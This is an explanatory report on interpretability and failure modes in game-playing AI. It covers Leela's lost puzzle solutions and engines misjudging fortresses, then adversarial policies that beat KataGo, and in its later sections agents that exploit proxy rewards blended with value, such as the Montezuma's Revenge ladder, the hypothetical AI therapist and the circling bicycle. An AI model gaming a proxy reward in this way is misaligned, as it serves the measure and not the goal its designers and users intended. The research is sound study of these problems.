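### Puzzles solved and then lost

Sandmann and colleagues asked which move the same network would choose if its calculation stopped early. Its layers are numbered from 0 to 14. To read a choice off layer 10, for example, they switched off everything that layers 11 to 14 add and passed the activations to the policy output, which gave a probability for every legal move. Researchers first used this technique, called the logit lens, on language models.

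As a test of whether these early choices were meaningful, the layers played chess against each other. Their ratings rose from 609 at layer 0 to 1,082 at layer 10, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from about 900,000 on Lichess, keeping only those that were hard for a weaker network. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's remaining moves once the right first move had been played, so the network could finish the win from there. The same filters, without the forgetting requirement, yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

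In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, so the player's material drops below its starting level at some point. The right first move is a check in 76.9% of the puzzles and a capture in 77.9%, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues then used the network's value output to evaluate two positions from each puzzle, one after the right move and one after the move the network had chosen. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it gave the player a better chance of winning after the right move. In one example, Black can sacrifice the queen and force checkmate on the next move, but the network retreats the queen. In another, White can sacrifice a rook to win Black's queen, but the network moves the king aside.

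| | Queen sacrifice | Rook sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sacrifice at layer 10 | 59.3% | 82.7% |
| At layer 12 | 88.3% | 80.7% |
| At layer 13 | 30.6% | 50.8% |
| In the final output | 5.8% | 31.6% |
| Final probability of the move played instead | 37.0% | 53.0% |
| Estimated chance of winning after the sacrifice | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Estimated chance of winning after the move played | 0.3% | 0.9% |

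Lin and colleagues did not make this comparison for the checkmate that another Leela network missed.

### Whether the network had worked out the win

A move can rank first at an early layer simply because it is a capture. Both sacrifices in the table are captures, and each had about half of the probability at layer 0, where the network generally gives captures high probabilities. A network that always favored captures would pick the right move in many such puzzles without calculating anything.

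Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The effects followed the same pattern as for solved puzzles but were somewhat smaller. Probes predicted the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the right move's rank depended on look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues had identified a connection that carries information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Sandmann and colleagues cut it in 2,068 forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they instead cut all 4,095 other connections in the same part of the network. When they cut a second, similar connection along with the first, the right move lost first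 place in 44.4%.

These percentages are minimums, since the information may also travel by other routes. But in many of the forgotten puzzles, the right move may have come first because it was a forcing capture, not because the network had worked out what followed. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) gives a related reason for caution about layer readouts that rely on rank. A move can reach first place at some layer because the other moves have dropped.

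The network often drops the right move very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, that move still ranked first after the first half of the last layer, which passes information between squares. It fell from first place in the second half, which processes each square separately.

### The shift from attack to safety

To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves affect features of the position. They used the hand-written scores from Stockfish 8, as McGrath and colleagues had done in probing AlphaZero. For a feature $c$, they calculated

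$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. The result is the average change in the feature if the layer picked moves at random according to its own probabilities.

Suppose a player has only two moves. An attacking move raises the player's threats by 60 hundredths of a pawn and lowers king safety by 20. A quiet move raises king safety by 30 and leaves threats unchanged. At a layer that assigns the attack a 70% probability, the preference is +42 for threats and −5 for king safety. If a later layer assigns the attack only 30%, the figures become +18 and +15.

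On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. In the late layers, the preference for these fell while the preference for protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats rose. By the end, all four were at similar levels. (Sandmann and colleagues warn against comparing the levels of different features, so the trends are more informative.)

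The late layers also add caution where it does no harm. These positions came from ordinary games, and playing strength rises most in the same layers that become more cautious. An early layer that attacks at every opportunity would lose to a stronger opponent, so much of the shift is probably an improvement. But some attacks do win, and in those positions the same caution can lose the game.

### Steering against caution

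The shift towards safety could accompany the lost solutions without causing them. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations directly. For each feature and layer, they calculated the direction $v$ in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final output's preference for that feature. They averaged the direction over positions from ordinary games, so it contained no information about the puzzles. They then added it to the activations $h$ on every square:

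$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{h}\,v$$

Here $v$ has length 1, $\bar{h}$ is the average size of the activations in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the network away from the feature.

The best result came from steering the network at layer 13 to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. This raised its solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. Sandmann and colleagues chose the steering strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other, repeating this for 200 random splits. Random directions, tested the same way, did much worse. With the strength fixed at −0.5, a push half as large as the activations, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. At this setting, it also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the strength.

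So caution does cause the network to miss wins, but it is less certain that steering works by recovering solutions the network had already found. Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles in which the right line had not ranked first at any layer. Those rates imply that roughly 240 of the 519 gained puzzles, nearly half, had no earlier solution to recover, or at least none that the layer readouts could detect.

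A simpler explanation is that caution lowers scores on puzzles. Each puzzle has one clearly best move, often a sacrifice, so almost any push towards aggression should raise the score. Sandmann and colleagues call the puzzles adversarial for this reason. They tested steering on puzzles and not in whole games, where less caution might do more harm than good.

The final layer's caution can help in some positions and hurt in others. Layer 13 solves only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves, so the final layer corrects about 5,500 of them. Among the forgotten puzzles, the final layer gets about 3,800 wrong that layer 13 had right. Its changes therefore help more often than they hurt, even in puzzles.

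One experiment supports the idea that steering removes an obstacle. Sandmann and colleagues steered as early as layer 2, this time strengthening the network's preference for exposing the enemy king, and recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. About three-quarters of the right move's gain in probability came in the final layer, which had become less likely to suppress that move. If early steering had helped the network find better solutions, the gain should have come in the middle layers.

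It is also unclear whether Sandmann and colleagues changed "safety" or something else. Stockfish 8's threat score might mostly mark captures and checks, in which case steering would simply make forcing moves more likely. They measured how closely each feature tracks these types of move. Steering tended to work somewhat better with features that track them more closely, but three of the four safety features worked better than this relationship predicts. The exception was the player's own king safety, which helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9% at best. The evidence that the network gives too much weight to threats is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gives too much weight to king safety.

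Stockfish's scores also describe a position after a single move, and the network may represent danger in a way those scores don't capture. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but they tested cause and effect in only one network.

### What training asks for, and what search repairs

A network could become too cautious because its training rewards caution. Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learns to predict how often a search visits each move, so if the search had avoided sacrifices, the policy would have learned to avoid them too.

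Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search made 93.1% of its visits to the right move, and it visited that move most often in 99.4% of the puzzles. By contrast, the network's final output gave the right move a median probability of only 15.9%. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the policy strongly towards the solution.

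Sandmann and colleagues think the positions most likely never came up in training. Caution works in most positions, and the network also played cautiously in rare ones where caution loses.

Search also corrects most of these mistakes in play. At each step, Leela's search follows the move with the highest

$$Q + cP\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is its policy probability, $n$ is the number of visits to it, $N$ is the number of visits to all moves and $c$ is a constant. In the example with the queen sacrifice, suppose the search has visited the sacrifice and the retreat once each. On a scale from −1 to +1, their values are +0.998 and −0.986. With $c$ at the engine's starting value of 1.745, the sacrifice scores 1.07 and the retreat −0.53, although the policy gave the retreat more than six times the probability. A low policy probability can delay the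 first visit to a winning move, but after that visit the value usually decides.

The table shows how often the engine found the right first move in forgotten puzzles under different search limits. Sandmann and colleagues also tested an engine that took its policy from layer 13 and its values from the full network.

| Positions the search may examine | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
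| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When the search is limited to one position, the engine plays the policy's top move. The first row is therefore zero by definition, because a forgotten puzzle is one that the normal policy gets wrong. The rows below it show that the engine searches longer for the same win because the final layer favors safe moves.

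### A conflict between policy and value

This finding comes closer than any other on chess networks to showing a preference that goes against the agent's own estimate. The network plays a safe move although its value output rates the position after another move higher, often by a wide margin. In the two examples, the value function gives the safe moves less than a 1% chance of winning, so it cannot be overrating safety, and whatever favours those moves is in the policy.

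But the network does not have these two values in front of it when it chooses. The 97.0% figure comes from positions that the researchers set up afterwards and gave to the network one at a time. When Sandmann and colleagues instead asked for the value of the puzzle position itself, before any move, the value output missed the win as well:

| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles, before the move | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
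| Solved puzzles, before the move | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% |

After the right move, the average chance of winning in the forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the two outputs do not contradict each other when both are computed from the same position.

The low value before the move makes sense as a forecast of the network's own play, because the policy will probably miss the win. If the network picked its move according to the policy's probabilities, its chance of winning would be the average of the chances after each move, weighted by those probabilities. In the forgotten puzzles, this average is 23.0%, close to the value output's 21.6%. The right move contributes 12.8 percentage points, more than half of the average. The policy gives that move 16.9% on average, and the chance of winning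 afterwards is about 76%.

The policy's error can also count as a mistaken estimate, because in these puzzles it badly mispredicts which moves a search would visit. On this reading, the network chooses safety because it has learned that quiet moves usually turn out best, not because it ranks safety above winning. It favors quiet moves even in positions where they are wrong.

This explanation fits the check on the training target, but it leaves out that, in at least some of the puzzles, information about the winning line moved the right move into first place before later processing pushed it down again. A network that had failed to find the win would not show this. The late layers seem to let a general tendency toward cautious moves outweigh a specific calculation. This conflict within the policy need not involve any goal of being safe.

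A program would show a stronger preference for safety if it compared the values of both positions and still played the safe move. Leela's search makes that comparison, and with 2,048 positions to examine, it plays the winning move in all but 0.9% of the forgotten puzzles. The training search missed the solution in 49 puzzles, and Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in every one. In most of these, the search passed over the winning move because the value output mistakenly rated the resulting position as lost.

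## What do engines do when material and winning come apart?

Researchers can test whether an engine treats material as an end by using positions where extra material cannot win the game or is not needed to win it.

### A lead that cannot win

A fortress is a position in which one side has more material but cannot break through if the other side defends well. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tests chess programs on an extreme example proposed by the physicist Roger Penrose. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, a lead of 29 points on the traditional scale. But pawns box in Black's king, queen and rooks on one side of the board, so none of them can move. The three bishops can move, but only on dark squares. White's pawns stand on light squares, and the white king can stay on light squares too, so the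 bishops can never attack anything. White draws by moving the king between light squares, and any other first move loses.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simpler case. White has extra pieces, including rooks, but the board is locked. Black can move the king around for the rest of the game and never has to capture a rook that White offers. Stockfish scores the position as winning for White until its search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule. The earlier three-move example was an invented version of the same problem.

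Engines usually shuffle when a material lead doesn't give them a winning position, moving pieces back and forth without a plan. This does no harm if the position is a draw anyway. But an engine that overrates its position may take risks to avoid a draw and can lose as a result. Zahavy and colleagues recount that in 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura locked the position against Rybka, then one of the strongest engines, and offered it sacrifices. Rybka pressed too hard for a win and lost.

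### Trading a win for a queen

Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, give an example in which capturing material throws away a win. White can take Black's queen with a knight, losing only the knight in return, and all the leading programs of the time did so. Black then closes the position, and White cannot break through despite having a queen against a bishop. The endgame expert Mark Dvoretsky had pointed out a slower, winning plan in which White leaves Black's queen alone and brings the king and knight around to win a pawn on the edge of the board.

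The programs chose material over a win, but they also predicted that the material would win. Once the fortress was in place, Rybka scored White between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns ahead at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. The curve that converts material leads into expected scores puts 6.8 pawns at about 98%, but the true value was 50%. Searching deeper did not help because White still had the extra material at every depth.

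Guid and Bratko used this to detect fortresses. In a won position, the score normally rises with search depth because the engine finds more of the progress the winning side can make, but in a fortress it stays flat. They tested Rybka and another engine, Houdini, on 12 fortresses from Dvoretsky's book, and the scores levelled off in all 12. They did not run the same test on a set of winnable positions, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would mistake a winnable position for a fortress.

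At least one winnable position can look like a fortress. In another of Dvoretsky's examples, White breaks through by sacrificing two of the last three white pawns. The scores of White's other moves barely change as the search deepens, and with its normal settings Rybka did not choose the breakthrough even at a depth of 30 half-moves. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every move, the breakthrough scored highest at a depth of 17. Rybka's normal search had neglected the winning move because it began by losing material, so overrating material can hide a win as well as make a draw look like a win.

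### How newer engines fare

Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions, including two by Penrose, other fortresses and variations on them. Most are draws, but adding or removing a piece makes some of them winnable. The researchers counted a position as solved if the program's score after searching was close to the true value.

| Program | Solved with a short search | Solved with a long search |
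|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Diverse AlphaZero, main player | 40.9% | 50.3% |
| Diverse AlphaZero, any player | 43.4% | 54.7% |

The first three programs had 2 or 20 minutes per position. The AlphaZero programs had 1 million or 100 million simulations, and their longer searches also used networks from a larger training run, so we cannot attribute all of their improvement to the extra search.

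Stockfish 8 did hardly any better with ten times as much search time. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for recognising fortresses, did nearly as well in 2 minutes as Stockfish 15 did in 20. This suggests that code for recognising particular kinds of position can replace a lot of search.

Diverse AlphaZero is a single network that plays as a team. During training, every player except the main one receives a bonus for reaching positions that its teammates don't. The last row counts a position as solved if any player got it right, so getting that score requires someone who knows the answer to pick the player. Even without the bonus, the main player beat the ordinary AlphaZero in the long search, possibly because it trained against more varied opponents.

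Leela has built fortresses against Stockfish in tournament games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing but closed the position and drew. Stockfish scored itself 7 pawns ahead after searching 11 billion positions. Its score stayed above 3 for more than 100 moves, and the paper says a score of 3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%.

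The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish rated its position as essentially a certain win. Leela gave up its queen, the most valuable piece, to set up a fortress that improved its chance of a draw. Stockfish spent the next 32 moves rearranging its queen and rooks, which could not break through. An engine that valued material for its own sake would have had a reason to keep its queen.

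These games don't show that Leela handles fortresses well in general. Leela Chess Zero's *Achilles heel of Chess engines* (2018) reported that Leela handled fortresses no better than traditional engines did and perhaps shuffled even more in closed positions. The LessWrong post says that Leela still does no better than Stockfish on constructed positions like the post's locked board. Leela's successes may depend on whether a fortress resembles positions from its training games.

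Stockfish 18's developers claim that it judges fortresses better but give no solve rate to support this. Martan (2026), in the forum discussion *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement*, tried a later development version and Leela on a composed position that White can draw. Leela picked the right first move at once but did not give a draw score until its main line reached White's tenth move. Stockfish gave one once its line reached the eighth. An engine can therefore find the right move while misjudging the result, so a test based on scores may underrate its play.

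According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, the problem has lasted because Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of test games, and detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. A fix that saved half a point in one game out of 200 would add less than 2 Elo points, and a slight loss of speed could cancel that out. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish that handled fortresses properly.

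### Why the scores are wrong

Engines could misjudge fortresses because they lack experience of them or because their evaluations favor material even when it doesn't help them win. In an experiment that bears on this, Zahavy and colleagues started half of AlphaZero's training games from their test positions, without giving it the solutions. The only reward was still the result of the game.

| Training | Positions solved |
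|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.6% |
| Self-play that includes all the test positions | 96.2% |
| The same with other changes, including varied fifty-move counters | 100% |
| Self-play from 36 positions, tested on 17 others chosen at random | 88.2% |
| Self-play from 36 positions, tested on the best-known Penrose position and its variations | 11.8% |

(Zahavy and colleagues give 3.6% here but 40.9% elsewhere for what seems to be the same kind of AlphaZero with the same amount of search. They mention two different margins for a correct score, which may account for the gap.)

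Playing out the positions corrected nearly all of AlphaZero's errors, although nobody had programmed it to give material less weight. It had presumably encountered few positions like these in ordinary self-play, where a lead of several pieces almost always wins. The last two rows show that AlphaZero could then judge new variations on a fortress it had practised, but not a fortress of a different design.

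Results from individual positions also count against a simple preference for material. Zahavy and colleagues tried variations on Penrose's position with a web version of Stockfish that was not running at full strength. It recognised the draw when Black had one free bishop but not when Black had two. It also recognised the draw when three extra pawns, traditionally worth the same as a bishop, replaced the second bishop, but not when there were four. The researchers suggest that engines may misjudge positions above some threshold of material, but that cannot explain why the second bishop and the three pawns had different effects. The bishop gives the engine many more moves to search, which may matter as much as its value.

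In another fortress, adding a black rook that had nowhere to go made the position easier for Stockfish to evaluate. An engine that simply overrated material would have done worse with the extra rook. In a further variation, White had a clear win but Stockfish scored the position as a draw.

AlphaZero's errors are stranger still. In the best-known Penrose position, according to Zahavy and colleagues, its network rated White as winning before search, even though White was 29 points behind. After the search, AlphaZero rated White as losing. If the description has the sides the right way round, the network's first error had nothing to do with favouring the side with more material. (The value of a position after White's move may have been recorded from Black's point of view, in which case the network did favour the extra pieces.)

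In all these cases, the engine's estimate is wrong. Stockfish scores a fortress as a win, plays as if it were one, and lowers its score when the search reaches the draw. An engine that valued material for its own sake would correctly score the fortress as a draw and still choose it over a move with better winning chances. None of these studies reports such a choice, but they could easily have missed one because they mostly measured scores rather than moves. However, an engine that always plays the move its search scores highest could not make such a choice.

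### A mistake about living stones in Go

Strong programs can also make confident mistakes that don't come from overvaluing a feature. In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards.

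In the most effective attack, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as alive and keeps predicting a win until it is too late to save the ring. More search makes the attack less effective, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo searched millions of positions per move. Human players could learn the attack and use it.

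KataGo failed to defend the ring because it misjudged whether the ring could be captured, not because it valued stones above winning. If its only goal had been to keep as many stones as possible, a correct forecast would have made it defend sooner.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on constructed examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring. AlphaZero had similar trouble with fortresses, where training on some designs did little to help it judge another. In both games, training corrected the errors it covered but did not teach the program the general idea.

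### Winning without more material

A program that estimates only the result gains nothing by increasing a lead that is already enough to win. If one move keeps an extra rook and has a 99.8% chance of winning, and another gives the rook away to reach a simple ending with a 99.9% chance, the program gives the rook away. If both moves are certain to win, the choice depends on small errors in the network's estimates.

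AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, became known for slack moves, which gain fewer points than the best move available. The player with more points wins a game of Go, and the margin doesn't matter. AlphaGo was built to maximise its chance of winning, so when it was ahead it would give up points to avoid a small risk, or for no visible reason. Similarly, early versions of Leela moved pieces back and forth without making progress in won chess endgames, and sometimes gave away pieces they didn't need.

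This behaviour is good evidence that material is not an end for Leela. In a won endgame, keeping a spare rook does not lower the chance of winning, so a program that valued pieces even slightly for their own sake should keep it.

A program can also fail to win a won position if it scores all winning positions the same. Guid and Bratko tested an older version of Rybka with a king and rook against a lone king, one of the easiest endings to win. With a search of four or more half-moves, it gave every winning position a score of 4.92, so the scores could not be used to choose moves that made progress. In 100 games from positions where it could force checkmate in 16 moves, Rybka failed to win 19 within the fifty-move limit when searching 10 half-moves. With a search of only 2 half-moves, the scores varied, and it won every game in a test from randomly chosen positions. Guid and Bratko conclude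 that an evaluator has to guide the program towards the win as well as identify won positions.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues found the same weakness in a program that plays without search (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They trained transformers on 10 million human games in which Stockfish 16 had estimated the winning chance after every legal move. The largest network had 270 million weights and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It predicts the winning chance after each legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction.

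The training data did not distinguish a very large advantage from a forced checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it would take, and divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins. The top bin starts at about 99.2%, which is a lead of about 13 pawns under the formula they used to convert Stockfish's scores. A position with that lead therefore received the same label as one with checkmate on the next move.

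As a result, the program sometimes played almost at random when it was winning easily. In one game, a smaller version could force checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. It had no record of its earlier moves, so it might not continue with the same plan on its next turn. Each extra move is also another chance to make a serious mistake. If that risk were 0.5% per move, 40 unnecessary moves would bring the total risk to about 18%.

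Ruoss and colleagues added a workaround for positions where the network gives its five best moves winning chances above 99%. The program checks this with Stockfish, then plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. They also set the score of any move that would immediately cause a draw by repetition to 50%, because the network is not given earlier positions. The program's rating was much lower against other programs (2299) than against people. One possible reason is that people tend to resign lost positions, whereas against programs it has to finish the game. Ratings from the two groups of players are also hard to compare.

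The transformer's aimless play suggests that it doesn't value material for its own sake, since it could have used the extra moves to collect more pieces. But this evidence is weaker than Leela's, because the transformer was trained on labels that didn't distinguish between overwhelming positions. Stockfish's own score keeps rising with extra material in won positions, as Spinnato's example with two rooks implies, so the engine will often take another piece when it hasn't yet found a checkmate. This could look like an attachment to material, but it also helps the engine make progress, since more pieces usually make checkmate easier to find.

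### Preferences that designers added

Leela's developers dealt with the shuffling by adding a third output to the network, alongside the policy and the value. It predicts how many moves are left in the game. When Leela is winning, the search gives a small bonus to moves that should end the game sooner and a small penalty to moves that should prolong it. Leaving out an adjustment for how clearly one side is ahead, a move's value becomes

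$$Q' = Q + \max\Big(-B,\; \min\big(B,\; k\,(m_0 - m)\big)\Big)$$

where $Q$ is the move's average value, $m_0$ is the number of moves expected to remain before the move, $m$ is the number expected after it, and $k$ sets how much each move counts. When Leela is losing, the sign reverses, so it prefers to prolong the game. Neither the bonus nor the penalty can exceed the limit $B$, which is only a few hundredths on the scale from −1 to +1. Suppose $B$ is 0.03. Leela can then choose a quick win with a value of 0.98 over a slow one with a value of 0.99. But a full bonus for one move and a full penalty for another differ by only 0.06, which cannot make up for a drop from 0.99 to 0.90.

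KataGo's designer, David Wu, added a preference for winning by more points, partly to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which the stronger player starts at a disadvantage. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), he describes a search that maximises the expected value of

$$u = w + c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

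Here $w$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $x$ is the final lead in points, $x_0$ is the lead the network predicts before the search, $b$ is the width of the board, and $c$ sets how much points matter. The arctangent flattens, so each additional point counts for less as the lead moves further from the prediction.

Suppose $c$ is 0.5 on a standard 19×19 board. Finishing 19 points better than predicted adds $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Winning instead of losing adds 2, so those 19 points are worth 12.5 percentage points of winning chance. The program would let its chance of winning fall from 99% to 87% for a certain gain of 19 points. It would never trade a certain win for a certain loss, because the points term stays between −0.5 and +0.5.

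A program with this formula can choose a move that it rates as less likely to win because the move should gain more points. More accurate forecasts would not prevent this, because the program's designer made the margin part of what the search maximises, along with winning. AlphaGo's search had no such term, and it gave up the extra points.

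## What goes wrong when a value estimate is used as a reward?

When a search looks $n$ moves ahead, it scores a line of play by adding up the rewards along the line and the estimated value of the last position:

$$r_1 + r_2 + \ldots + r_n + V(s_n)$$

Chess gives no reward before the end of the game, so an unfinished line scores $V(s_n)$, the estimated value of its last position, and a finished line scores its true result. If a program can hold a promising position, worth 0.7, for ten moves, the line scores 0.7, the same as if it had held the position for one move, because the search counts the estimate only once, in place of the rest of the game.

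Suppose the agent receives the estimate as a reward on every move. Ten moves in a position valued at 0.7 earn 7 and a hundred earn 70, while a win earns 1 and ends the game. Even if the estimate is accurate, the agent earns the most reward by staying where it is likely to win and never winning.

### Blending reward and value

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied agents whose reward contains some value by mistake. They call the mistake conflation. The true reward $r$ expresses what a person wants for its own sake, and $V_*$ is the value of each state if the agent acts as well as possible from there on. A proxy reward $\hat{r}$ conflates the two if

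$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive number $c$ and some constant $k$, which only change the scale and the zero point. The degree of conflation, $\beta$, is above 0 and at most 1. At 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value.

Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step.
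- The instrumental goal comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, $M$. The agent then goes back to the common state.

The task never ends, so the agent's aim is to maximize average reward per step. Take $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step in each of the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst average possible.

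Suppose the proxy is correct except that it pays $M/20 = 1$ at the instrumental goal:

| Behaviour | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

The proxy still gives 20 times as much reward for a visit to the terminal goal as for a step at the instrumental goal. But the agent can reach the terminal goal only about once in 102 steps, so it gets nearly five times as much reward by staying at the instrumental goal as by repeatedly going to the terminal one. Even a reward of 0.2 per step at the instrumental goal, a hundredth of $M$, would be enough to keep it there.

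Blending value into the reward rewards the agent for being at the instrumental goal, because a state one step from the terminal goal has almost the same value as the terminal goal itself. In this example, the instrumental goal's value is 18.6 above the common state's and only 1.2 below the terminal goal's. With the common state fixed at 0, a blend with 10% value raises the proxy reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 0.96. Once value makes up about 6% of the blend, the agent's best behaviour under the proxy reward is to stay at the instrumental goal instead of moving on.

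Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, an agent that maximises the proxy ends up with a true average of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Both conditions are needed because the switch comes when value makes up roughly $1/M + \varepsilon$ of the proxy. A 5% share therefore does no harm in the example above, but with $M = 2{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, about 0.06% is enough to cause the switch.

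### How value gets into a learned reward

A chess programmer doesn't need to risk using a value estimate as a reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives chess as an example of a task whose reward people can write down exactly.

For tasks harder to specify, developers often learn the reward from human choices. People compare two short clips of behaviour and pick the one they prefer. The standard method is to assume that people judge each clip by its total reward, and then find the rewards that best explain their choices.

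But people also care about where a clip is leading. Suppose two clips each show a single step from the same state. Neither step brings any reward, but the first ends in a state whose value is 2 higher. In the model that Marklund and colleagues use, a person picks the first clip with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

The standard method can fit this preference only by giving the first clip's end state a reward 2 higher. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind that link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, an agent trained on that reward stays at the instrumental goal whenever $M$ is above about 1.01 (at $\varepsilon = 0.01$). Moving on is worthwhile only if $M$ is above 1, so the agent stays in almost every case where it should move on. With longer clips, the method recovers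 a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe harm there too, but their proof covers only single steps.

Something similar seems to have happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on this and other Atari games with rewards learned from people. To complete a level, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the learned reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder. This fits their explanation, though it doesn't show how closely the learned reward matched the value of each state.

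### When a blend does harm

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a task vulnerable: the agent can visit the high-reward states only rarely, and it can often visit some high-value states where the reward is well below average. Montezuma's Revenge has both, because the agent can complete the level only once but can stand on the top rung indefinitely.

Changing the three-state example shows why both matter. If the agent could always leave the common state at the first attempt, a round trip would take three steps and earn 21 under the proxy that pays $M/20$. The agent would move on, because the trip would earn 7 per step and staying would earn 1. If the agent had to leave the instrumental goal after one step, it would collect the extra payment once per round and still go on to the terminal goal.

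Marklund and colleagues' example outside games is a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion, first for a minute and later for longer. If the learned reward function rewards short exercises, and cured patients stop coming, the therapist could get the most reward by repeating the short exercises forever. Marklund and colleagues expect a well-meaning company would notice and fix this fault, but worry that others would take its place.

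They proved their result only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem to later work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real tasks, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. The two properties are therefore a plausible guide to where the problem will occur, but nobody has shown that they are sufficient.

### Bonuses that cancel out

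Designers sometimes reward progress on purpose, because an agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end. This practice is known as reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a bonus for riding towards the goal but paid no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. (Marklund and colleagues describe it as circling the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm's own account puts the starting point at the centre.)

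Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides, reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Each step costs 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. The table shows what happens if the agent steps forward and then back again:

| Bonus | Step towards the goal | Step back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| +3 for a step towards the goal | +2 | −1 | +1 |
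| +3 towards the goal, −3 for a step back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

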